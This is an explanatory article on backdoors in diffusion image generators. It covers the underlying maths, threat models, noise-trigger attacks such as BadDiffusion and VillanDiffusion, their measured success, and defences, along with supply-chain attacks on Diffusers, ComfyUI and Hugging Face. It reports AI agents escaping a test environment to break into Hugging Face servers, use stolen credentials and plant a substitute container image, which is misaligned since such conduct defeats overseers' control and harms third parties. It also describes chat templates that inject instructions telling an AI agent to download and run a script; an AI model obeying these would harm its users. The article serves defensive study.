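# Backdoors in diffusion models: how they work, what defences catch, and the case for stronger safeguards

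## How diffusion models work and what a backdoor is

A diffusion model generates an image or other output by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of text-to-image generators, work this way. Developers release many such models as checkpoints, which are files of trained weights that other people can download, run and adapt. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model and that a particular input, the trigger, activates. The model makes ordinary images unless it receives the trigger, which causes it to produce the attacker's target instead.

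*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) traces the vulnerability of these models to two common practices. Developers train on large datasets from open sources, which may contain poisoned examples. They also publish pretrained models on open platforms such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can just as easily post a manipulated one.

### From image to noise and back

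Training starts with real images and ruins them. In the forward process, a little Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) enters the image at every step until almost nothing else remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps. There is no need to run them in order, because one formula gives the noisy image x_t at any step t:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

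Here x_0 is the clean image and ε is a fresh draw of noise of the same size. The cumulative noise schedule a_t starts just below 1 and falls towards 0, so the image fades as the noise grows.

Ho and colleagues rescale pixel brightness from the usual 0 to 255 onto a range from −1 to 1, so a light grey pixel of brightness 204 has x_0 = 0.6. If the noise at that pixel is ε = −0.5, then around step 207 of their schedule, where a_t is about 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.18. Around step 675, a_t is about 0.01 and the noisy value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.995 × (−0.5), or roughly −0.44, which is close to the noise value of −0.5.

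The model learns the reverse process. A neural network receives x_t and the step number and predicts the noise ε. Training lowers the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², the squared error of that prediction, where ε_θ is the network's output and θ stands for its weights. If the network predicts −0.5 at step 207, rearranging the first formula returns the pixel exactly: (0.18 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.6. If it predicts −0.4, the estimate is 0.525, which is slightly too dark. The same slip at step 675 gives about −0.4, a dark pixel in place of a light one. An estimate from heavy noise is that fragile, so the model removes only a small part of the predicted noise and then runs the network again:

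x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z

β_t is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at step t (a_t is the product of all the factors 1 − β up to that step), and σ_t · z is a small dose of fresh noise. To make a new image, the computer draws pure noise for the last step, t = 1,000, and works down to t = 1. The starting noise is therefore an input to the model, and anyone who can alter it has a way to influence the picture.

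### The parts of a text-to-image system

Running this loop on full-size images takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. To reduce the computation, they first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. They then ran diffusion on the latents, using the same formulas.

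Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for Diffusers, its library for running these models, describes how the components work together. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that guide the denoising. The denoiser makes the prediction at every step. A sampler, which the library calls a "scheduler", contains the rule for moving from one step to the next, and samplers differ in how they balance speed and quality. The image decoder converts the finished latent into a picture. The library packages these components in one object, so a user typically loads them all with a single command.

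The prompt reaches the denoiser through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V. The layer computes Q from the image features and K and V from the encoded prompt; d is a scaling constant. The product QKᵀ scores how well each region of the image matches each token (a word or piece of a word). The softmax turns each region's scores into shares that add up to one, and the region receives a blend of the tokens' V values in those proportions. The shares for one token, laid out over the image, form an attention map. In an example from *CoCoNO* (2024), a paper on choosing better starting noise, the maps for "cow" and "buffalo" are brightest where each animal stands.

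Both the denoiser and the text encoder have changed. Older Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net as denoiser and CLIP as text encoder, and CLIP accepts only 77 tokens. According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer that keeps separate weights for text and image tokens, while models such as Imagen and PixArt adopted T5-XXL, a text encoder with 4.7 billion parameters. *DiTailed* (2026) describes a further shift to rectified flow, in which the model learns straight paths between noise and data and needs fewer steps. These changes limit how far older results apply to newer models. For example, *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark by Lin, Zhou and colleagues, ran its experiments on Ho and colleagues' design and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which both use U-Nets.

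Users can also attach a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that gives a base model a new style or subject while the original weights stay frozen. Some adapters respond only to a special word, such as "Realism" in Hugging Face's example, which their authors openly call a trigger word. Trigger words are therefore an ordinary feature of these models. A backdoor differs in that its author hides the word or its effect.

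### The two goals of a backdoor

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presented the first attack on the diffusion process itself. In its account, the attacker has two goals. The model should perform about as well as a clean one while the backdoor is inactive ("high utility") and produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present ("high specificity"). In the paper's demonstration, a model for celebrity faces made normal faces from plain noise, but made a fixed picture of a cat when the noise had a pair of eyeglasses blended in.

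Lin and colleagues express the same two goals as one quantity for the attacker to minimise. In simplified notation:

L = w_1 · L_text + w_2 · L_noise + w_3 · L_utility

L_text measures how far the model's images from triggered prompts fall from the target, and L_noise does the same for triggered noise. L_utility compares the backdoored model with the clean one on identical ordinary prompts and noise. An attack through the prompt alone sets w_2 to zero, and one through the noise alone sets w_1 to zero. The utility term makes backdoors hard to notice because it trains the backdoored model to match the clean one on the inputs that a buyer or reviewer would try.

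That term also separates backdoors from indiscriminate data poisoning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists poisoning that aims at an "availability breakdown", in which the system stops serving its users properly. Routine testing tends to reveal such damage. NIST also describes targeted poisoning, which changes the result for a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger pattern.

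A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules without changing its weights. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks as altered prompts or images that get past a safety checker. They work on a model that nobody has tampered with, and better filtering may stop them. A backdoor, by contrast, is a fault in the weights that can make the model produce a harmful image from a harmless-looking prompt.

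Malware in a model file differs from a backdoor because it is code that runs on the victim's computer when someone loads the file. A backdoor consists only of weight values, so a scan for malicious code can miss it, and a file with good weights can still carry malware. An intruder who breaks into the server that runs a model needs neither a backdoor nor malware in the model file. NIST leaves attacks on such platforms to traditional cybersecurity, although it makes this division less clear elsewhere by mentioning malicious code from suppliers under "model poisoning".

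### Why a generator differs from a classifier

Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, where a small pattern of pixels on a stop sign could make the model read it as a different sign. A classifier usually takes one kind of input and chooses from a fixed list of labels. Lin and colleagues argue that conclusions from that setting may not hold for diffusion models. A text-to-image system takes a prompt, noise and sometimes an image to edit, and passes them through several networks, any of which an attacker might alter. It also runs over many time steps. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that acts only within a chosen window of those steps and leaves the earlier part of the generation looking normal.

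The range of targets is open-ended too. Lin and colleagues sort them into five types:

- **Fixed image:** every triggered input yields the same picture, whatever else the prompt contains.
- **Patch:** the model makes the requested image and stamps a set pattern on part or all of it.
- **Added object:** something extra appears. In the benchmark's own examples, "dog" yields three dogs, or a dog and a zebra.
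- **Replaced object:** a prompt for a dog yields a cat, ideally with the rest of the scene intact.
- **Added style:** the picture turns black and white, say, or takes on the manner of Picasso.

Attackers can combine these. Aiken and colleagues place a small patch at varying positions in several target images, and only when the user asks for one particular class. A defender of a ten-class classifier can check each class as a possible target, but a defender of a generator has no such list to check.

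### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. When the target is a fixed image, researchers often report the mean squared error between the output and the target instead. When the target is an object or a style, a person or a program has to judge whether it appeared. Lin and colleagues used two automatic judges to score EvilEdit, an attack that swaps a dog for a cat. The success rate was 37.1% according to an image classifier and 61.1% according to GPT-4o, which answered yes-or-no questions about the same task. Success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.

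An attack can also have a high success rate but lose most of the prompt's other content. Lin and colleagues introduced the preservation success rate (PSR) to measure how much of that content survives when the trigger is present. GPT-4o breaks the non-target part of the prompt into questions, such as whether the image contains a black dog, and the PSR is the percentage of positive answers. On the dog-to-cat task, an attack on the text encoder from the *Rickrolling* paper reached an ASR of 96.8% but a PSR of only 5.5%, meaning the cat appeared but nearly everything else in the prompt was missing. EvilEdit's PSR was 85.25%. A user would more easily spot the *Rickrolling* attack, even though its ASR is far higher.

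Researchers usually measure a model's utility on ordinary inputs with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better. The score depends on which real images they use. Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out test images. A good FID is also weak evidence that a model is safe. When Chou and colleagues poisoned half the training examples in the face dataset, the backdoored model's FID was about 10% better than that of the clean model they started from.

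### Threat models

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker controls. The weakest attacker controls only some of the training data, and leaves altered examples where a developer will collect them. Lin and colleagues tested one attack of this kind, which only mislabels part of the dataset, and GPT-4o detected the target patch in 34.1% of triggered images. Another patch attack, which also changes the training objective, reached 99.6% with far better image quality. Lin and colleagues suspect that the data-only attack was weakened by their prompts, which were longer and more realistic than the simple template in the original study. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence against using stronger attackers' success rates to predict how well poisoned web data would work.

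Chou and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process. The attacker trains or fine-tunes a model and publishes it. The user downloads it, checks measures such as FID, and accepts the model if the results match the advertised ones. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added. A rate of 5% was enough to implant the backdoor in most of their settings with small images, while the larger face images needed 20%. An attacker who runs the training can choose any rate, so a low required rate matters most when the attacker can only slip examples into someone else's data.

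An attacker can also start from a finished model and release an altered copy. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, describes ways to do this that take fewer resources than full retraining. Personalisation methods, normally used to teach a model a new subject, can implant a backdoor with a few images. EvilEdit directly changes a few parameters in the cross-attention layers, without training or data.

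Someone then has to supply the trigger when the model runs. In its taxonomy for predictive systems, NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at run time. Aiken and colleagues regard this second requirement as the flaw in most work on noise triggers. They argue that an attacker cannot normally access the starting noise on a victim's machine, so a near-perfect success rate when the trigger is present has little practical value. In their threat model, the victim uses the downloaded model to produce training data, and the backdoor activates at a rate the attacker set in advance.

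The criticism holds for a model that runs privately and generates its own noise. It is weaker when outsiders supply images for editing, or when the attacker is a customer of an online service and can enter the trigger. Prompt triggers are easier to deliver, because an unsuspecting user may type an ordinary word that acts as the trigger or paste in a prompt from elsewhere that contains it.

Threat models also state how much of the model the attacker and the defender can each see. Someone with white-box access can inspect the weights and internal activity, while someone with black-box access can see only inputs and outputs. Wei and colleagues add a grey-box setting, in which the attacker can extract the intermediate results of each denoising step but not the weights. Among defenders, a company that downloads a checkpoint has white-box access, while a customer of a hosted generator has black-box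 access and can judge the model only by the images it returns.

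## Where an attacker can enter an image-generation pipeline

A small design studio that generates its own product pictures might download a version of Stable Diffusion that a hobbyist has fine-tuned for product photography, add a LoRA adapter for a particular style of lighting, and load both with Diffusers. The hobbyist would have started from a base checkpoint that its developer trained on pictures and captions from the web. The designers might work in ComfyUI, where users build an image workflow by connecting boxes called nodes, and run it on a rented server with a powerful graphics processor.

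An attacker could enter at any point in this pipeline. Training data, checkpoints and adapters determine what the model has learned. The library, plug-ins and server run code, and an attacker who controls that code can also replace the weights.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What the attacker could change | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped training data | Some of the pictures or captions that a developer collects | The links between words and images that the model learns | Almost nothing, since users rarely see the training data |
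| Base checkpoint | The training run, the publisher's account or a convincing imitation of that account | Any of the weights | An unfamiliar publisher, or a file that differs from the developer's original |
| Fine-tuned copy | A copy of the base model and an account to publish from | Any of the weights | Very little, because a fine-tuned copy is supposed to differ |
| LoRA adapter | An adapter that people want to use | The model's behaviour while the adapter is attached | Odd images that stop when the user detaches the adapter |
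| Loading library | A repository that the victim loads, and a flaw in the library | Whatever the user's account can reach on that computer | Perhaps an unexpected code file; the model still works |
| Workflow plug-in | A plug-in that the victim installs, or a weakness in an honest one | Whatever the program can reach, including checkpoints | A busy processor or strange network traffic |
| Hosted server | Login details or an unprotected way in | Weights, prompts, outputs and software | For a remote customer, only a change in the images |

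### Training data and weights

An attacker who only plants pictures and captions on the web has the least control, because the developer decides which examples to keep and how to train on them. Poisoning 5% of the data would take 50 million examples in a collection of one billion, but only ten in a fine-tuning set of 200. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model is therefore an easier target than the base model's developer. Even so, data-only poisoning did much worse in Lin and colleagues' comparison than an attack that also controlled the training.

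An attacker who publishes a checkpoint only needs to persuade people to download it, for example by imitating a trusted name. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI release and contained data-stealing software. The page showed 244,000 downloads, but according to Claw Times, HiddenLayer thought the number might be inflated and found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated. PrivacySavvy's *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Delivers Malware, Gets 244K Downloads in Hours* adds that six more repositories carried the same malicious loader under names resembling DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma. These were malware attacks, but a backdoored checkpoint could gain a false reputation in the same way.

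Fine-tuned copies are harder to check for tampering than originals. A user can compare a supposed original with the file its developer published, and any difference is a warning. The studio's product-photography model differs from its base by design, so this comparison can't show whether someone added a backdoor. The hobbyist may also unknowingly pass on a backdoor that was already in the base checkpoint.

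An adapter is a smaller file for an attacker to prepare than a full model, and it gives people an easy reason to install it. MasqLoRA, which uses a prompt trigger, hides a backdoor in an adapter. An adapter with an advertised trigger word could also have a second, undisclosed one. Detaching the adapter is a simple test, but it helps only if the user has already noticed something wrong.

### The loading library

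The Diffusers library has about 7 million downloads a month. When a user loads a model, Diffusers reads a configuration file that lists the model's components, then fetches their weights. Some repositories also include their own Python code for an unusual pipeline. Because that code could do anything on the user's computer, Diffusers is supposed to run it only if the user approves it through a setting called `trust_remote_code`.

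Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, described several ways around this safeguard in *FaceHugger*, which Zafran published on 27 July. All the flaws arose because the library checked for custom code in one step and decided which code to load in a later step. If the later step found code that the check had missed, the library ran it without the user's permission.

The research covers three entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws:

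- **CVE-2026-44827** (severity 8.8 out of 10): the two steps recognised custom code by different rules, so a repository could include a file that passed the check and still ran.
- **CVE-2026-45804** (7.5): the library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, and an attacker could change the repository between them.
- **CVE-2026-44513** (8.8): the check did not cover some combinations of sources, such as a model already on the user's disk with pipeline code from elsewhere. A GitHub user called Vancir reported three variants.

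The flaw in the timing of requests is the hardest to exploit. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, which existed only when the user did not already have the files. They considered it impractical to catch every new download this way, but thought the owner of a popular repository could catch some users by chance. If a repository had 10,000 first downloads a day, spread evenly, there would be about a 3.5% chance at any moment that one of them was inside the gap.

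A victim of the timing flaw would have had little to notice. The load succeeds and returns a fully working pipeline, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* (2026). An attacker could also restore the repository afterwards, so later visitors would find nothing suspicious.

Zafran reported the first two flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. Zaban and Shani date the corrected version, 0.38.0, to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. The fix had been available for almost three months when the flaws were reported in the news on 28 July, so only people who had not upgraded were still at risk. Zaban and Shani demonstrated the attack themselves and do not describe anyone else using it.

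In December 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described a separate flaw in how Diffusers reads checkpoints, which could let a malicious file run code when a user opened it. Zafran also found a timing flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, that could let a repository's owner replace code after a user had approved it.

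Upgrading Diffusers fixes the three vulnerabilities from July, but the corrected version will still load a backdoored checkpoint as readily as a clean one, because the backdoor is in the weights and needs no custom code.

### Plug-ins and exposed servers

ComfyUI's plug-ins, called custom nodes, are Python programs, and some of them run any code that a user types in. This may be convenient on a designer's own computer, but on a server that anyone can reach without a password, it lets strangers run their own code.

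ComfyUI's developers knew of the general danger before the 2026 attacks. In a January 2025 post, they named two plug-in packages in which people had found vulnerabilities and announced limits for the official registry (ComfyUI, 2025). They planned to block plug-ins that run arbitrary code, install other software while running, or disguise their own code, and they wanted a way to disable malicious plug-ins remotely.

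On 12 March 2026, researchers at Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, learned of a server where an attacker had left a growing collection of tools open to view. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports that the tools searched the address ranges of large cloud providers for ComfyUI servers, checked each for a plug-in that would run code, and tried to install one if none was there. Censys found more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers exposed to the internet, excluding decoys set up by researchers.

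The attacker's own files recorded one round of the search:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses checked | about 6,400 |
| Live ComfyUI servers | 624 |
| Servers with the plug-in manager installed | 359 |
| Servers marked as vulnerable | 214 |
| Servers that already had an exploitable plug-in | 80 |
| Successful break-ins logged | 97 |

About one in six of the live servers appears in the log as a successful break-in, though the true share may be somewhat different. Censys checked servers that the attacker had marked as vulnerable and confirmed that many were open. Some required a login, either because the attacker's tool had made mistakes or because the owners had since secured them.

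The attacker wanted computing power, which the malware used to mine the cryptocurrencies Monero and Conflux. A companion program could also turn a server into a relay for other people's internet traffic, possibly so that the attacker could sell access to it. To help the malware survive a clean-up, the attacker's tool installed a fake plug-in called "GPU Performance Monitor", which downloaded the malware again every six hours. The tool also altered the workflow that ComfyUI opens at startup.

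The malware hid its processes under names that looked like ordinary parts of the system, though an owner might have noticed a slow server or an unfamiliar plug-in. The Hacker News found that a malicious package on GitHub began to deliver a newer version of the malware on 2 April and returned to the older one by 9 April. The tool could install that package directly from GitHub, so rules for ComfyUI's official registry would not have been enough to stop it.

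One of the attacker's scripts also listed some of the checkpoints on each server it found. Anyone who can run code on such a machine could probably replace those files, and the studio's designers would then be using a different model under the same name. The campaign is good evidence that criminals break into image-generation servers in large numbers, but Censys describes them using that access for mining and relaying, and reports no tampering with weights or images.

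Customers of a hosted image generator depend on the operator to prevent these attacks, because they cannot inspect the plug-ins or compare the weights with an earlier copy.

### Malicious files on the model hub

The studio got its checkpoint from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the security site Malspark, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two actors. All five were language models in GGUF, a common file format for running such models at home. Together they had 2,428 downloads, but the number of people may be lower because one person can download a file several times.

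The attacks relied on the chat template, a small piece of text and logic that prepares each conversation before the language model receives it. One actor, Mir2k, had hidden a Windows remote-control program at the end of two model files, in a part that the loading software doesn't read. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed the templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program.

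The other actor, timdedid, used a trigger phrase that, when it appeared in a user's message, made the template add a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This closely resembles a backdoor, but the trigger was in the template and the model had not learned it. Düzgün's cleaning tool can rebuild such a file with safe contents without changing any weights.

Other counts are far higher because they measure different things. According to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Another company, JFrog, found more than 100 models that could run arbitrary code. A flag may point to a risky file format or an unusual instruction with an innocent purpose,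 so Protect AI's figure is not a count of attacks. Düzgün's five are specific malicious files, but they cover only attacks through GGUF files, so they are not a total for the whole site.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled the hub itself could replace a trusted model without imitating anyone. In July 2026, AI agents gained some of that control at Hugging Face when they used a malicious dataset to run their own code on the servers that process users' uploaded datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and they had escaped from their test environment.

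Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site) after a break-in. The company also checked its published software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) and found them clean.

The agents did write to other parts of the site. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Agents published at least one malicious dataset and used public dataset repositories to exchange commands and store private data. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face's early statement about datasets therefore needs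 some qualification, but OpenAI's account does not contradict the finding about models.

The access was still serious because an account with write permission can normally replace files in its own repositories, including checkpoints. The agents also attempted a similar substitution inside OpenAI. They put their own container image into an internal store under the name of a trusted one, so a later request for the trusted image could have returned theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run the agents' image. If an attacker did the same with a checkpoint, a user who requested the right model by name would receive the attacker's weights.

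### Why a malware scan cannot find a learned backdoor

Many older checkpoints use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, so loading a pickle file can run an attacker's program. Scanners look for suspicious calls or pieces of known malware, but they can miss them. The Next Web describes a technique called nullifAI, in which attackers broke Hugging Face's scanner by compressing the file in an unusual way. Safer file formats avoid much of the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

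A learned backdoor is stored in the model's weights. Suppose that one weight in a cross-attention layer is 0.0132 in a clean model and 0.0157 in a backdoored one. Both values are normal, and ordinary fine-tuning also changes many weights by small amounts. The harmful effect comes from many weights acting together when the network processes the trigger. A scanner that checks the file for executable code therefore can't detect the backdoor. A defender has to run the model or analyse how the weights function as a network.

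An attacker can also hide a program in the weights without creating a learned backdoor. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), which stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. Those digits have little influence on what the network does, and a separate program must extract and run the malware. A learned backdoor needs no such program, because the network's ordinary calculations produce the target.

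A headline about backdoored models may not refer to anything a model has learned, because "backdoor" is also used for conventional malware. The Next Web writes that security companies found models with "hidden backdoors" on Hugging Face in 2024, but its examples are programs that give an attacker remote access to a computer. Censys also uses the word for the fake ComfyUI plug-in that reinstalled the malware.

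### Evidence of weight backdoors in public use

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an image model with a learned backdoor in public use. The harmful part of the ComfyUI campaign and the fake OpenAI repository was executable code. In the models that Düzgün found, it was a mixture of hidden programs and written instructions. The Diffusers flaws would also have let an attacker run code. Together, the incidents show that attackers exploit the channels through which people obtain and run models.

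These findings are also poor evidence that learned backdoors are absent. The scans looked for malicious code, hidden data or poisoned templates, and a checkpoint with a learned backdoor could pass all of them. A victim might never discover the backdoor either, because one strange picture looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, whereas stolen passwords and a busy graphics processor eventually attract attention.

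The attackers' motives give some reason to think weight backdoors are less common than malware. The criminals in these cases wanted data, computing power or control of a machine, and malicious code provides those directly. A backdoor in an image generator only changes its output, which would be useful to someone who wanted to insert advertising or propaganda, or to corrupt another system trained on the images. Such a person would have good reason to avoid malware, because a scanner might catch it. How often anyone has tried this is unknown.

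## Backdoors triggered through the starting noise

A model that turns random noise into pictures can learn to produce a chosen image when the noise contains a trigger. In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues trained a model to generate a cat from noise containing a pair of eyeglasses. The attack gives the target image its own forward process, which ends at noise containing the trigger. Later attacks extended this idea to other targets, samplers and types of model, and to triggers that look like ordinary noise.

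### How BadDiffusion changes the forward process

In ordinary training, the forward process fades a picture into noise centred on zero. BadDiffusion keeps that process for the clean training examples and uses another for the poisoned ones:

x'_t = √a_t · x_target + (1 − √a_t) · r + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_target is the attacker's target, and r is an ordinary training picture with the trigger pasted over part of it. The last term is the same noise as before. As a_t falls from 1 towards 0, the target fades out and r fades in, so the process ends at noise centred on r instead of zero.

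When a_t is 0.25, its square root is 0.5, and the mean is half target and half r. A pixel that is −0.4 in the target and 0.8 in r then has a mean of 0.2, with noise of standard deviation about 0.87. By the end, its mean is close to 0.8. In the ordinary process, the same pixel would have a mean of −0.2 at this point and about zero at the end.

The correct prediction is still the noise ε for a clean example, but it is ε plus a certain multiple of r for a poisoned one. To generate an image, the sampler subtracts part of the network's prediction at every step, as usual. If the starting noise contains the trigger, the network predicts noise and r together, so each step removes a little of both and the picture moves towards the target. Without the trigger, the prediction contains no r and the same steps produce an ordinary picture. The victim's software therefore needs no changes. To activate the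 backdoor, the attacker only has to add the trigger to the starting noise, not the whole of r.

The network has to recognise the trigger under heavy noise. A shift of 0.5 in a single pixel would be lost in noise with a standard deviation of 1, but one of the triggers, a grey box, covers 14 × 14 pixels. The average of 196 noise values typically differs from zero by about 0.07, so a shift of 0.5 across the whole box would be seven times the usual variation, which ordinary noise would almost never produce by chance.

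### Results on small photographs and faces

Chou and colleagues tested the attack mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They started from a clean model that Google had released. They used two triggers, the grey box and a small stop sign, and five targets, including a shoe and a hat. For each combination of trigger and target, they generated 10,000 images from triggered noise and compared them with the target. One of their measures, structural similarity (SSIM), is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

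Their detailed results weaken the claim that a poison rate of 5% is usually enough. At that rate, the average SSIM was between 0.27 and 0.65, depending on the trigger and target, so the fine-tuned models reproduced the target only partly or only sometimes. At 10%, the average was above 0.9 for every combination of trigger and target.

The 5% figure holds up better for models trained from scratch, as the results for the grey box and the hat show:

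| Poison rate | SSIM, fine-tuned | FID, fine-tuned | SSIM, from scratch | FID, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.31 | 8.5 | 1.00 | 18.0 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 8.9 | 1.00 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 10.3 | 1.00 | 24.6 |

Google's clean model had an FID of 14.8. Fine-tuning it took an eighth as many passes through the data as training from scratch, and the resulting model produced much better ordinary images. An attacker who can publish a checkpoint therefore has little reason to train from scratch.

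Raising the poison rate too far can damage the ordinary images. At a poison rate of 90%, FID reached 55 for a model with the grey box as the trigger, but stayed at about 8 with the stop sign and the same target. Chou and colleagues suggest that simple triggers make training collapse more easily. Trigger size also mattered. When they shrank the grey box from 18 pixels a side to 4, the SSIM for the hat fell from 0.94 to 0.03, as one would expect if the network has to average over many pixels to find the trigger.

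The attack also worked on the 256 × 256-pixel faces of CelebA-HQ. At a poison rate of 20%, the mean squared error between the triggered images and the cat was 0.003, compared with 0.385 for the clean model. The grey box and hat were harder to implant in this model, with an error of 0.066 at 20% that fell to 0.001 at 30%.

### Pruning and clipping

Chou and colleagues also tried two countermeasures. One, adversarial neuron pruning, comes from research on classifiers, where disturbing the weights of a backdoored model can make it collapse to the attacker's chosen label. The team disturbed the weights of their diffusion models, hoping the target image would appear.

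The search sometimes nearly reconstructed the target, but it was unstable. Doubling its learning rate could ruin the result. In one run on a model with a 5% poison rate, the error of the reconstructed target fell to 0.030 in the third round, but by the fifth the reconstruction was a black image. Chou and colleagues could identify the best round because they already knew the target, which a real defender would not.

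Chou and colleagues discovered the other countermeasure, clipping, by accident. At each step, the sampler can use the network's prediction to estimate the finished picture. Clipping moves any pixel value in that estimate outside the range from −1 to 1 to the nearest limit. For the grey box and hat at a 20% poison rate, it cut the SSIM from 1.00 to 0.28 and left the FID at 8.9. In the early steps, the correction for r pushes the estimate far outside the allowed range, so clipping probably removes part of what the backdoor depends on. Chou and colleagues left the detailed mechanism to later research and warned that more advanced attacks might survive the defence.

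### More kinds of target

BadDiffusion always targets one fixed image. TrojDiff, an attack that Chen, Song and Li published in 2023, can have three kinds of target, according to *TrojFlow* (Qi and Xu, 2024): a single image, such as Mickey Mouse; a class the model already knows, such as the horses in CIFAR-10; and a class from outside the training data, such as handwritten sevens. The trigger can be a white square in one corner of the noise or a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, blended into the noise.

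A backdoor that targets a class, such as horses, is harder to notice than one that targets a fixed image. Triggered noise yields a different horse each time, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 should produce horses anyway. According to Qi and Xu's account of the TrojDiff results, the choice of target makes little difference to how well the attack works. However, TrojDiff requires the attacker to alter the sampler as well as the training.

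### Other schedules and faster samplers

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) extended their earlier attack to other noise schedules and to more samplers, without altering the samplers. Some models, for example, keep the picture at full strength and add more and more noise until the noise hides it, instead of fading the picture out. *VillanDiffusion* gives the picture, r and the noise separate schedules, and derives from them how much of r the network should include in its prediction.

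The change of sampler matters more in practice. The original sampler adds fresh noise at each step and usually takes about 1,000 sequential steps. Truong and colleagues explain that DDIM, a faster method, can skip steps with some loss of quality. In their usual form, DDIM and several other fast samplers are deterministic, meaning they add no fresh noise during sampling.

BadDiffusion fails with these samplers. Chou and colleagues compared the two attacks using the stop sign as the trigger, the hat as the target and a poison rate of 20%. The table gives the mean squared error between the triggered images and the hat. A clean model scores about 0.24, so a score near that means the backdoor had almost no effect.

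| Sampler | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| UniPC | 0.235 | 0.0001 |
| DPM-Solver | 0.235 | 0.0001 |
| PNDM | 0.236 | 0.00007 |
| DDIM without randomness | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| DDIM with full randomness | 0.019 | 0.146 |

The reason is that samplers differ in how much weight they give the network's prediction. A random sampler uses the full weight because it also has to remove the fresh noise it keeps adding, while a deterministic sampler adds no noise and uses half the weight. Ordinary images come out well either way, but the deterministic sampler applies only half of BadDiffusion's correction for r, so it doesn't produce the target image. VillanDiffusion trains the network with a correction twice as large. This correction is too strong for a fully random sampler, which explains the last row of the table. Users can set DDIM's randomness anywhere from 0 to 1. VillanDiffusion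 still reproduced the hat well at 0.4 but did badly from 0.6 upwards, while BadDiffusion failed at every tested setting below 1.

The first paper already contained signs of this problem. With the stop sign as both trigger and target, BadDiffusion's error under DDIM was 0.128, against 0.148 for a clean model. The attack had very nearly failed, though Chou and colleagues described it only as "less effective" with such samplers. Someone who downloaded a BadDiffusion model and chose a fast sampler would have unknowingly disabled the backdoor. Defenders can't rely on this, because an attacker can train for the samplers that people are most likely to use.

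VillanDiffusion also worked on latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, but the stop sign and hat needed a 70% poison rate there. On a model with the growing-noise schedule, about 70% of triggered runs succeeded, and FID on ordinary images rose by 12.7%.

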